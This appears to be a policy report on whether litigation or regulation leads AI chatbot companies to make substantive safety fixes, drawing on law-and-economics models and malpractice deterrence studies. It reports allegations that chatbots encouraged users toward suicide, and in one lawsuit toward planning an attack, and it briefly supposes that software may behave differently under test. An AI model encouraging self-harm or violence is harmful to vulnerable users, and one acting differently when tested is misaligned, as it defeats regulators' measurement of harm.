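# Lawsuits or regulation: which makes AI developers fix safety problems in consumer products

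## The two kinds of pressure and how to recognise a real safety fix

Consumer AI products are software that ordinary people use directly, most often chatbots. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are companion chatbots, designed or marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented personalities. OpenAI and Character.AI have both faced lawsuits over deaths, and both have changed their products since. It is much less clear whether such changes make users safer, and whether courts or regulators do more to bring about the ones that do.

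Tort law lets an injured person sue for money over a civil wrong. Product liability, the branch of tort law that covers defective goods, makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings. Under negligence, the maker pays only if it took too little care, while strict liability makes it pay for harm from a defect however careful it was. Regulation is binding rules that a legislature or agency sets and public bodies enforce, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Tort law and regulation can both work by deterrence, meaning that a company takes more care because it expects to pay or be punished otherwise. They differ in who starts the process and in who, if anyone, can order a change to the product.

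### How a product lawsuit runs

A guide for journalists on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, describes the stages of a civil suit. The injured person, or plaintiff, files a complaint that states what the company did wrong and what the plaintiff wants. Plaintiffs usually ask for money, in the form of compensatory damages for their loss and sometimes punitive damages as well. They can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a plaintiff wins only damages, the company can keep the product as it is and treat the payment as a cost of business.

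The company normally has 21 days to answer. It can first file a motion to dismiss, arguing, for instance, that the law recognises no such claim. This stage matters a great deal in chatbot cases because the current suits are among the first to test whether AI companies are liable at all for harm from conversations, as Axios reported in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. If the case survives, each side must hand over relevant internal documents in discovery, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. The plaintiff may learn what the company's staff knew about a danger, but the public often does not, because the questioning is closed and the material stays out of the trial record unless a party introduces it.

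After discovery, either side can ask the judge to decide the case without a trial. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claims are more likely true than not. The vast majority of cases end before then, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, and settlement terms often stay secret.

A company may change its product at any of these points, and Character.AI did so at the first. In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after intense involvement with its chatbots, filed a wrongful-death suit. The company introduced limits on sexual dialogue with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Discovery may also prompt changes, because a documented danger looks worse if the company still hasn't dealt with it. A settlement can include injunctive terms, or promises to change conduct, but a private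 plaintiff may accept money alone.

In Psychiatric Times' *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?* (2025), the lawyer Dov Grunschlag explained that courts generally exclude evidence of later safety measures from product-liability cases so that companies will take them. Defendants therefore have little reason to delay repairs for fear of seeming to confess.

### How regulation runs

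Regulation starts from a statute, and the broadest one for American consumer products is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) police "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC (2025) defines a practice as unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Companies cannot tell from such a general definition exactly which practices it covers, so the agency can write a rule that names particular ones. It can start only if it has reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and it must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. A new kind of product can therefore do a good deal of harm before a rule exists.

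The FTC can demand information at an earlier stage. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their conduct, even for a study with no enforcement purpose. A company that ignores the order eventually owes a penalty for each day it fails to respond. The FTC used this power in the inquiry into seven chatbot companies that Nolan (2025) described in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It did not need an injured plaintiff or a theory of who was to blame.

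In an inspection, officials examine the premises or the product directly, as they do with food plants and aircraft. The FTC does not list routine inspection among its investigative powers, so it depends heavily on what chatbot companies write down and hand over.

When the FTC enforces the general ban on unfair practices, penalties come last. The agency usually begins with a complaint, and the company may sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. Once the resulting order is final, the FTC can ask a federal court to impose a civil penalty for each violation of that order. If a specific rule already exists, a company that knowingly violates it can face penalties without a prior order, which is a large part of the reason for having rules. As with lawsuits, a company may act early, when a bill is introduced or it receives a letter of questions, long before anyone can fine it.

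### Suits by state attorneys general

A US state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, can also sue. In *Consumer Protection 101*, the National Association of Attorneys General says most of this authority comes from broad state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and lists injunctions, civil penalties and repayment to consumers among the remedies. The attorney general acts for the state and does not represent the individual victims. The office can demand documents before suing, which most private litigants cannot do, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026).

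Lawsuits by state attorneys general take the form of litigation but serve the purpose of public enforcement. This report counts them as litigation because the state still has to persuade a judge or negotiate a settlement under threat of trial. FTC inquiries and orders count as regulation. Including the state lawsuits makes litigation look somewhat more effective, since attorneys general routinely seek changes in conduct and private plaintiffs often do not. Each of these lawsuits is therefore marked as publicly brought, so that readers who would class them as regulation can do so.

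### Four tests of a fix

A substantive fix measurably lowers the rate or severity of harm in ordinary use and lasts after the pressure ends. A cosmetic fix is visible but leaves the rate of harm about where it was. The company's motives do not enter into it; a sincere effort can turn out cosmetic. (Research on symbolic compliance, the adoption of policies and notices that signal obedience to the law without changing conduct, helps explain how that happens.) Four tests separate the two kinds of fix:

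1. Default: does the product behave differently for a user who never opens the settings?
2. Measurement: do people independent of the company find less harm than before?
3. Users at risk: does the change hold for those most likely to come to harm, such as a suicidal teenager deep in a long conversation, or a child who gave a false birth date?
4. Duration: is the change still in place after the case or inquiry closes?

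Measurement deserves the most weight because it is the only test of harm itself. But good measurements are scarce and tend to arrive late, whereas anyone can check a default setting on the day of release.

Suppose a chatbot displays a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide. This changes the default for every user, but the pop-up by itself doesn't change the chatbot's next reply. A father has sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google responded that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline multiple times, Axios reported. The allegation and Google's response could both be true, which is why counting referrals is no substitute for measuring harm. One disputed case is little evidence of how often referrals help, and some users surely do call. A better measurement would compare what happens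 in conversations, and to users, with and without the pop-up.

ChatGPT's parental controls are opt-in. A parent sends an invitation, and the controls work only after the teenager accepts, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing parental controls*. The teenager can also unlink the accounts later. The controls fail the default test because nothing changes for families that don't take part, and their value depends on how many families use them.

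Social media companies have offered similar tools for years, with poor results. NBC News based its headline *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* on figures that Snapchat and Discord disclosed to the US Senate. On Instagram, under 10% of teenagers had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Surveys of parents give much higher numbers. The Family Online Safety Institute found in *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) that 47% use controls on smartphones, but that figure is self-reported and covers controls on a whole device. The companies' own counts are a better guide to how many parents use a tool inside a single app.

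If 10% of teenagers have linked accounts and the control halves the harm among them, total harm falls by only 5%, assuming that linked teenagers run the same risk as the rest. They may well run less, since a teenager in trouble at home has good reason to decline the invitation to link. Even linked accounts give limited protection. Parents cannot read the chats through ChatGPT's controls, as TechRepublic noted in *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, so they depend on automatic alerts in an emergency. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm explicitly on more than a dozen new linked accounts in 2026, and its testers received no alerts.

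Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would introduce a default block on open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10% of the app's 20 million users. Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction in its guidance on the app. This is a far bigger change than a pop-up because it prevents the conversations in which minors could be harmed.

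The block's weak point is identifying minors. Bloomberg Government, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), reported both praise for the block and questions about age verification. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes its age limits as easy to evade with a false birth date, though that evidence is anecdotal and seems to predate the block. The teenagers most attached to a character have the strongest reason to lie, so the block could work for most minors and still fail the group it exists for. Some may also move to apps with fewer safeguards, in which case a fall in harm on Character.AI would overstate the gain.

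It is also unclear how long the block will last. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), expects its technology to stay in use under licence. Because the block is voluntary, it does not automatically bind whoever runs the technology next.

A severe change can also harm users. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a platform altered or ended users' relationships with an AI companion. Half involved safety, regulation or the rules of third parties such as app stores. For 19 of the cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. On average across these cases, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, although the plausible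 range just includes zero. Expressions of loneliness rose more where the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. These figures are based on the language of online communities, not clinical diagnoses, and the sample leans towards changes that had provoked complaints.

Teenagers' accounts fit the pattern. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers; nobody verified the writers' ages. One user had relied on an app to manage mental health and lost access for being a minor. Others wanted only the sexual content removed, and one quit after being asked for a face check. These accounts don't make a block cosmetic, but an honest count of harm has to include the harm the fix causes.

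### Who favours which mechanism

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, with courts as a backstop. It argues mainly that companies can quietly drop voluntary protections. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who interviewed Grunschlag for Psychiatric Times, puts his hope in class actions, where one suit covers many people with similar injuries. He thinks individual suits drag on and end in payouts too small to change how companies of this size behave. When asked whether class actions have improved corporate behaviour, Grunschlag offered only "a sense" that they have.

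Others think lawsuits can lead to regulation. The physicist and AI safety advocate Max Tegmark told Axios that the current cases could lead to required tests for specific harms before release. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) argues that other plaintiffs can copy the Florida attorney general's suit against OpenAI, and that legislators can use it as a list of things to prohibit. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the block on minors was a "good first step" and called for more from lawmakers and regulators. Senators from both parties have argued for civil and criminal liability as an incentive for AI makers, although Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* is more about cyberattacks and other misuse than consumer chatbots.

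The White House has resisted state regulation, including a Utah bill that would have made developers disclose their child-protection plans. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms are trying to word state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. A rule with such an exemption can look strict but leave out the product that causes the harm, so regulation may have little effect even after it passes.

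### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

Much of this argument rests on cases in which a company came under pressure and its product then changed. Character.AI's block on minors shows how little such cases can settle. When the company announced the block, it faced several lawsuits and the FTC inquiry. Journalists had found chatbots on the platform modelled on dead children and on a convicted sex offender. Two senators had announced a bill the day before. Each side can credit the cause it favours, because all of these pressures came before the announcement.

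In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention the lawsuits. That is some evidence for regulatory pressure, but it is not conclusive, because a defendant with cases pending has a strong reason to avoid crediting the plaintiffs, whatever the rules on later safety measures.

Timing can mislead in the other direction too. Few companies design and build a safety feature in a day, so the changes Character.AI introduced on the day of the Setzer complaint were probably under way before the filing. The company may have known the suit was coming, or it may have been responding to the death itself. And if deterrence works well, a company fixes its product before anyone sues, so there is no lawsuit to link to the fix.

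Showing that pressure caused a fix requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Internal documents from discovery sometimes provide one, when they record who decided on a change and why. Otherwise, researchers need a comparison. Do and colleagues made one in their study by projecting each community's earlier trend forward, using unrelated Reddit forums to account for general shifts in mood, and counting only the departure from that projection. The equivalent for lawsuits would be a comparison of similar companies, only some of which were sued. This is hardly possible for chatbots because the few large makers are all under several kinds of pressure at once. In older fields, researchers can use natural experiments, such as comparing injuries in two neighbouring states when only one has changed its liability law.

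## What economic models predict about liability and regulation

Economic models offer another way to study liability and regulation where chatbot makers can't be compared with one another. The models assume that a firm takes a precaution only if it costs less than the payments and penalties it avoids. Economists use them to work out what courts or regulators must do to make such a firm take care.

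### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk
- whether the injurer can pay for the whole harm
- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

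He thought liability generally suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. Consumer chatbots don't fit neatly into either category.

Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. A chatbot company holds the conversation logs and can count how often its product answers a suicidal user badly, whereas a regulator sees only the data it requests. However, the company often doesn't know what happened to the user after the conversation ended. A regulator could know more about that if it collected reports of deaths and hospital admissions across several companies.

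AI developers differ in how much they can pay in damages. Google could pay for a great many serious injuries, but a start-up with one companion app might be unable to pay for a single death. A company with too few assets to cover the damages is judgment-proof, and the threat of a larger award has no further effect on it.

The best reason to want regulation here is probably that developers may escape being sued for harm they cause. A suicide usually has several causes, the family may never see the person's conversations with the AI, and courts are still deciding whether the law recognises such claims. Someone who has become lonelier or more dependent may not think of it as an injury, and few lawyers would take the case.

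It is less clear whether liability or regulation costs less to administer. Lawsuits cost money only when someone sues, while a regulator needs staff even in a year without accidents. But a few chatbots account for a large share of use, so one testing programme could cover millions of people cheaply. Regulating small apps one by one is expensive, which would favour liability, but the firms that make them are also the least able to pay damages.

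### When using both beats using either

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses most of this mathematically. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm should therefore keep spending until another dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

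Under liability, the firm minimises a smaller sum, x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the lesser of the harm and the assets. If the harm is $10 million and one victim in ten sues, the firm behaves as though the harm were $1 million, so it takes some care but too little.

The regulator in the model knows how potential harm varies across the industry but not how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average risk. Under that standard, safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. Regulation works better than liability if suits are rare, if firms have few assets, or if firms pose much the same risk.

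When liability and regulation are both in force, every firm meets the minimum safety standard, and the more dangerous firms exceed it because they fear being sued. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would need without liability, which saves the safer firms money. Shavell found that this combination is best over a wide range of conditions between two extremes. At one extreme, suits are so unlikely or firms' assets so small that no firm would exceed the minimum, so liability adds nothing. At the other, every victim sues and every firm can pay in full, so regulation is unnecessary.

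In a 1990 paper subtitled *Substitutes or Complements?*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson also argued for using liability and regulation together. They reasoned that a firm that cannot tell what standard of care a court will apply in a negligence case may take too little care, and that a regulatory minimum can make up some of the shortfall. Chatbot makers face a great deal of uncertainty about that standard.

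Shavell's model doesn't distinguish real fixes from cosmetic ones, because it assumes that all spending on care lowers p, the chance of an accident, and it holds q, the chance that the company has to pay for one, fixed. A real company can also spend money to lower q, by adding features that look responsible to a jury. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce a level of actual care, but in practice a regulator may only be able to check paperwork.

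### A worked example

Suppose a firm's product causes 10 serious injuries a year, each a loss of $10 million, for a total of $100 million. A fix that prevents all of them would cost $20 million a year, so society would gain $80 million a year from it.

Suppose a product injures 10 people a year and one victim in ten sues and wins, so the firm expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. The firm won't spend $20 million on a fix that saves it $10 million. A pop-up costs $1 million and prevents no injuries, but it halves the firm's chance of losing in court, which saves $5 million. The firm therefore buys the pop-up instead of fixing the product.

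The table shows the annual cost of each choice to the firm, in millions of dollars, under different legal conditions. The figures are invented, and each case except the first is explained below.

| Legal conditions | Do nothing | Pop-up | Real fix | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One victim in ten sues and wins | 10 | 6 | 20 | Pop-up |
| Every victim sues and has a winning case | 100 | 51 | 20 | Real fix |
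| One in ten wins, damages multiplied by ten | 100 | 51 | 20 | Real fix |
| The same, but the firm has only $30 million | 19.5 | 12.6 | 20 | Pop-up |
| One in ten wins, regulator checks for a document | 11 | 7 | 21 | Pop-up |
| One in ten wins, regulator tests for harm | 60 | 56 | 20 | Real fix |

If every victim wins in court, the firm pays for all the harm it does, so the real fix saves it more than it costs. In the table, the pop-up still halves the firm's chance of losing, which is a generous assumption. If courts compensate every victim regardless of the pop-up, the $1 million spent on it is wasted.

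Multiplying damages by ten has the same effect on a rich firm, because the larger awards make up exactly for the missing lawsuits. But a pop-up persuasive enough to cut the firm's chance of losing in court by more than 81% would again be cheaper than the real fix. Raising damages without improving how courts judge safety measures therefore also increases what a firm gains by merely looking safe.

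A single award of $100 million would wipe out the capped firm's $30 million, and further awards could take nothing more. If the ten possible claims succeed or fail independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The firm's expected loss is then $19.5 million, just under the price of the real fix, and the pop-up reduces its total cost to $12.6 million. If every victim had sued and won ordinary damages instead, the firm would have bought the real fix, because without it the firm would certainly have lost everything. More lawsuits therefore give a firm with few assets a stronger incentive to fix the problem than bigger awards do. A firm with less than $20 million to lose would not buy the fix under either rule.

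Suppose that a regulator requires a written safety policy, which costs $1 million and prevents no harm. The firm must pay this whatever else it does, so the pop-up is still the cheapest choice. The requirement could even make the real fix less attractive. If the court accepts the policy as evidence of care and the firm's chance of losing halves again, its expected liability falls to $2.5 million.

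If a regulator measures injuries and fines the firm $50 million when they continue, the firm will choose the real fix as long as the chance of detection is above 28%. Above that level, the expected fine exceeds the $14 million difference between the real fix and the pop-up. This assumes that the firm can't pass the test without reducing harm outside it, which is a demanding assumption for software that may behave differently under test.

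The main distinction in the example is between penalties that depend on harm and penalties that depend on appearances, and courts and regulators can each impose either kind. Courts have one built-in advantage because they act only after an actual injury, while regulators can look at the users who never sue.

### Would the market have fixed it anyway?

The example leaves out customers, who may abandon a dangerous product. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that customers and regulators often put so much pressure on firms to make products safe that liability adds little. Only the safety that liability adds counts as its benefit, and society must weigh that benefit against the cost of the lawsuits.

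They gave several examples of buyers abandoning products they thought were dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Sales of Odwalla juice dropped by 90% after an outbreak of food poisoning. Audi lost 69% of its sales over reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although a government study later attributed the problem to the drivers. The Audi case shows how strongly buyers react to a perceived danger, but also that their perception may be wrong.

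Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was weakest for widely sold products, because these attract the most attention from journalists and regulators. They also put the legal and administrative cost at about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. But they accepted that liability can help when buyers don't understand the value of a safety feature, such as a stone guard on a lawnmower, and no regulator requires it. The threat of a lawsuit may then persuade the maker to fit the guard, though a court may be as poorly informed as the buyers and overlook its value too.

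The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They objected that the article demanded firm statistical proof for liability but accepted anecdotes about markets. They also objected that it judged regulators leniently, although regulators have small budgets, face political pressure and depend on companies for information. Markets also react late. Defective Firestone tyres had probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

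Goldberg and Zipursky also made two points that apply directly to chatbots. They argued that lawsuits, news coverage and regulation strengthen one another, so removing one would weaken the others. They also argued that if liability and regulation do duplicate each other, that is as much a reason to cut regulation as to cut liability.

In a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell denied that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products, and said that whether to do so depended on the product. They said their critics had ignored the cost of litigation altogether. They also defended taking existing regulation as given, and doubted that lawsuits were needed to expose dangers in popular products, since these would probably come to light anyway.

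Polinsky and Shavell make the stronger argument on cost, but consumer AI is a poor fit for the conditions under which they expect market pressure to work. They wrote that this pressure weakens when harm is infrequent, hard to trace to the product, slow to appear or concealed. Harm from a chatbot can be all of these. It may build up over months of private conversation that other users can't see. The users in most danger may also be the most attached to the product and the least likely to leave. Many chatbots are also free, so they have no price that could rise with the risk.

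Chatbots are also less regulated than the industries Polinsky and Shavell had in mind. They cited an annual budget of more than $856 million for the US road-safety agency and about 3,000 staff at the government centre that reviews drugs. New drugs generally go through clinical trials before sale. The FTC, by contrast, has mostly general powers over chatbots and no programme of routine inspection. If existing regulation is taken as given, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, liability has more to add for chatbots than for cars or medicines.

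The sceptics also make an exception for harm to strangers, because customers have less reason to punish a firm for injuries to other people. The lawsuit against Google alleges that a chatbot helped a user plan an attack. If it did, the people at risk would include many who had never used it, so the case for liability would be stronger.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some economists and lawyers hope that insurers could supply the missing inspection. A company that buys liability insurance passes its risk to an insurer, which has a reason to charge careless clients more, monitor them or refuse them cover. The danger is moral hazard, in which the client takes less care because someone else will pay. Trout (2025) asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard and leave less harm than liability alone would. Trout works at the Artificial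 Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Some have enforced safety codes, audited clients and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout found insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that injure people other than customers, and much less promising for product accidents and small risks, where market pressure already supports liability. He favoured legally requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. The rule would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear all the risk.

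Trout expects insurance to help least with product accidents, which account for most injuries to chatbot users, because market pressure to prevent them is strong. That pressure looks weak for chatbots, however, so insurers might have more room to improve safety than his general finding implies.

Another problem is that an insurer pays only for injuries that lead to claims. In the worked example, if one victim in ten wins, the pop-up cuts expected claims from $10 million to $5 million, so an insurer would recommend it. The insurer wants the real fix only when most of the harm leads to claims.

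Compulsory insurance is more useful against judgment-proof firms. Suppose a firm has $15 million in assets and every victim sues and wins. Without insurance, the firm can lose no more than $15 million, so it has no reason to buy a $20 million fix. With compulsory cover for the full harm, an insurer would charge it about $100 million a year without the fix and very little with it. The firm must then raise money from investors or customers to install the fix, or leave the market. This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the fix works, which is the same measurement problem a regulator faces.

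### Who invests when one company builds on another's model

Many consumer products run on a language model that another company built. This raises the question of which company should pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers unqualified legal advice.

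The provider first decides how much to invest in making its AI model safe. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the AI model. Next, each firm decides whether to add its own safety training, and then the firms compete for customers. In the basic economic model, only these firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. The provider gains from safety indirectly, because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

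Tsoy found that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it receives through fees only part of the value its safety work creates for others. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to a similar analysis. Which company is liable may therefore matter less than it first appears, since contracts between the companies can shift the cost back.

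In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in the AI model whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. A strict standard also cuts their profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had found in an earlier model that weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy did not find this effect, and attributed the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

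This work applies best to companion apps that rent a model from a larger company. It fits ChatGPT less well, since OpenAI both builds the model and sells the product. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce. The model assumes, as Shavell's does, that every dollar spent on safety makes accidents less likely, so it leaves out the possibility that a company spends money on a pop-up that doesn't prevent accidents.

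### What the models leave open

The predictions depend on quantities that nobody has measured well for chatbots, such as the share of injuries that ends in a payment. If that share is one in ten, the firm in the example does not make the real fix. At three in ten, it expects to pay $30 million, but the pop-up is still cheaper than the real fix, at $16 million. The firm switches only when the share passes 38%. That threshold depends on how much a visible safeguard sways a judge or jury, which is an empirical question.

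A model of this kind also cannot explain which sort of regulator a country will get. Testing for harm takes money, expertise and access to the product, while documents are easy for a regulator to demand and for a company to supply. Companies also help write the rules they will have to follow. Shavell assumed a regulator that wants to minimise total social cost and lacks only information, a useful simplification that poorly describes a legislature under lobbying.

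Real managers may not weigh expected costs the way they do in the models. One alarming verdict might influence them more than its probability warrants, or they might treat lawsuits as a problem for the legal department and never tell the engineers. A company could also make a real fix because a death horrified its staff. Any of these would make the injury rate differ from what the models predict, and only injury records from before and after a change in the law can show by how much.

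## Statistical studies of whether liability reduces harm

Dozens of studies have compared injury records before and after changes in liability law, mostly for medical and traffic injuries. In *Does Tort Deter?* (2021), van Rooij and Brownlee brought together the published reviews of this work. They found clear evidence of deterrence in only one area, the liability of company directors to their shareholders. In every other area, the evidence was too mixed to show whether liability reduces harm.

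Most of the studies are natural experiments based on reforms that weaken liability, such as a state cap on the damages courts can award against doctors. If liability reduces harm, patient injuries should rise in the state with the cap. Injuries may be rising everywhere for other reasons, so researchers subtract the change in states without a cap. If injuries per 10,000 patients rise from 100 to 112 in the state with the cap and from 100 to 104 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 8 extra injuries per 10,000 patients. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. They may not have, because states tended to pass such reforms when the risk of malpractice suits seemed unusually high (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*).

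### Doctors and hospitals

Medical malpractice is the best-studied area, and the reform researchers have examined most is a cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. Van Rooij and Brownlee drew on a 2019 review by Agarwal, Gupta and Gupta that included eight studies of how these caps affected care. Six found no change. According to van Rooij and Brownlee, one of the other two found fewer deaths among patients aged 45 to 65 after a cap, and the other found 6% fewer preventable complications of labour. Both results would be evidence against the idea that liability deters harm. But Courtemanche and Garuccio describe the labour study as finding more complications after caps, so reviewers disagree about its result.

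In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies, some of which measured liability by insurance premiums or past claims instead of legal reforms. The table counts the studies by what they measured, and some appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|
| Births, including injuries to babies | 9 | 7 |
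| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 7 | 5 |

Sage and Underhill (2020) argued in an editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, that the review may be biased towards finding no effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so a high number may reflect bad care, which would hide any deterrent effect. Studies of legal reforms mostly avoid this problem, but they are limited because many doctors don't know their state's law or when it changes.

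The main evidence that caps on malpractice damages hurt patients comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not. Preventable injuries in hospital rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was gradual, and the mistakes were usually not fatal. Earlier researchers may have missed the increase because they tended to count deaths and to look only at the period just after a reform.

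Zabinski and Black took their injury counts from hospital billing records, which miss some cases, and they conceded that some other change in the five states could explain their result. Courtemanche and Garuccio included that result in a survey of more than 100 findings and still concluded that caps generally don't make outcomes worse. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the survey, and hospitals have an interest in caps, but the survey also lists a study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps. Zabinski and Black's work makes it more likely that liability prevents some lesser injuries, but gives little support to the idea that it prevents many deaths.

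The standard of care that courts apply to doctors may matter more than the size of the damages they award. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, treatment improved in places where it had been poor. They found no decline in quality after states capped damages or relaxed the standard. If the same is true of chatbots, a ruling on what counts as an adequate safeguard could protect users more than a very large award.

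Malpractice liability changes what doctors do, but often not in ways that help patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe research on US military bases, where doctors are immune from malpractice suits over the care of active-duty patients. Those patients had fewer diagnostic procedures and lower hospital spending. A separate study of births under the same immunity found no evidence of an effect on outcomes. This fits the idea of defensive medicine, the medical counterpart of a cosmetic fix, in which doctors order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from suits. The evidence for it is uneven, though. Caps on damages seem to reduce some heart procedures without raising deaths, but they have no consistent effect on diagnostic tests, where one would most expect an effect.

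### Drivers

Several jurisdictions have adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from an insurer and the driver who caused the accident is no longer liable. If the fear of being sued makes people drive carefully, fatal accidents should become more common under these schemes. Six of the studies that van Rooij and Brownlee counted found increases of between 2% and 15%, five found no effect, and none found a clear fall. These results are slight evidence of a real but small effect, although journals may have been more willing to publish the expected result.

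Engstrom pointed out on Jotwell that some of the marked increases came from New Zealand and Quebec, which had adopted pure no-fault systems. Researchers using more sophisticated statistics on US states had found no such increase. Drivers are also a poor guide to companies, because careless drivers risk their own lives and nobody at a chatbot company runs that risk from a badly designed product.

### Company directors

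Shareholders can sue directors whose decisions damage the company, but directors can insure themselves against such suits, which creates moral hazard. Van Rooij and Brownlee report seven studies in which insurance was associated with riskier or more self-serving decisions. In one study of 72 firms that went public between 1992 and 1996, those with more insurance had worse share performance over the next three years. The researchers inferred that insured managers were more willing to sell overpriced shares. In other studies, firms with insured directors were more likely to overpay for acquisitions or have to correct their published earnings.

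Van Rooij and Brownlee treat the link between managers' insurance and risk-taking as clear support for deterrence, which probably overstates the evidence. Managers who plan to take risks have good reason to buy more insurance, so the insurance may result from the risk-taking rather than cause it. These studies also measure investors' financial losses, not physical injury.

A further six studies gave no clear sign that insurers curbed the risks their clients took, and researchers who interviewed people in the industry concluded that insurers did not monitor corporate behaviour. This evidence counts against relying on insurers as private regulators.

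### Some deterrence, but less than the models predict

In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) rejected the strong claim that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models suggest, but accepted the moderate claim that it deters a significant amount, though considerably less than the models suggest.

He went through the usual reasons to doubt that liability deters, such as insurance, ignorance of the law and inattention, and found each strong in some settings and weak in others. A driver's momentary lapse is hard to deter, for instance, but a manufacturer can catch its workers' lapses through quality control. Some of his evidence came from interviews and reports, which he admitted were "soft", so his conclusion is a judgement about a mixed record rather than a measurement.

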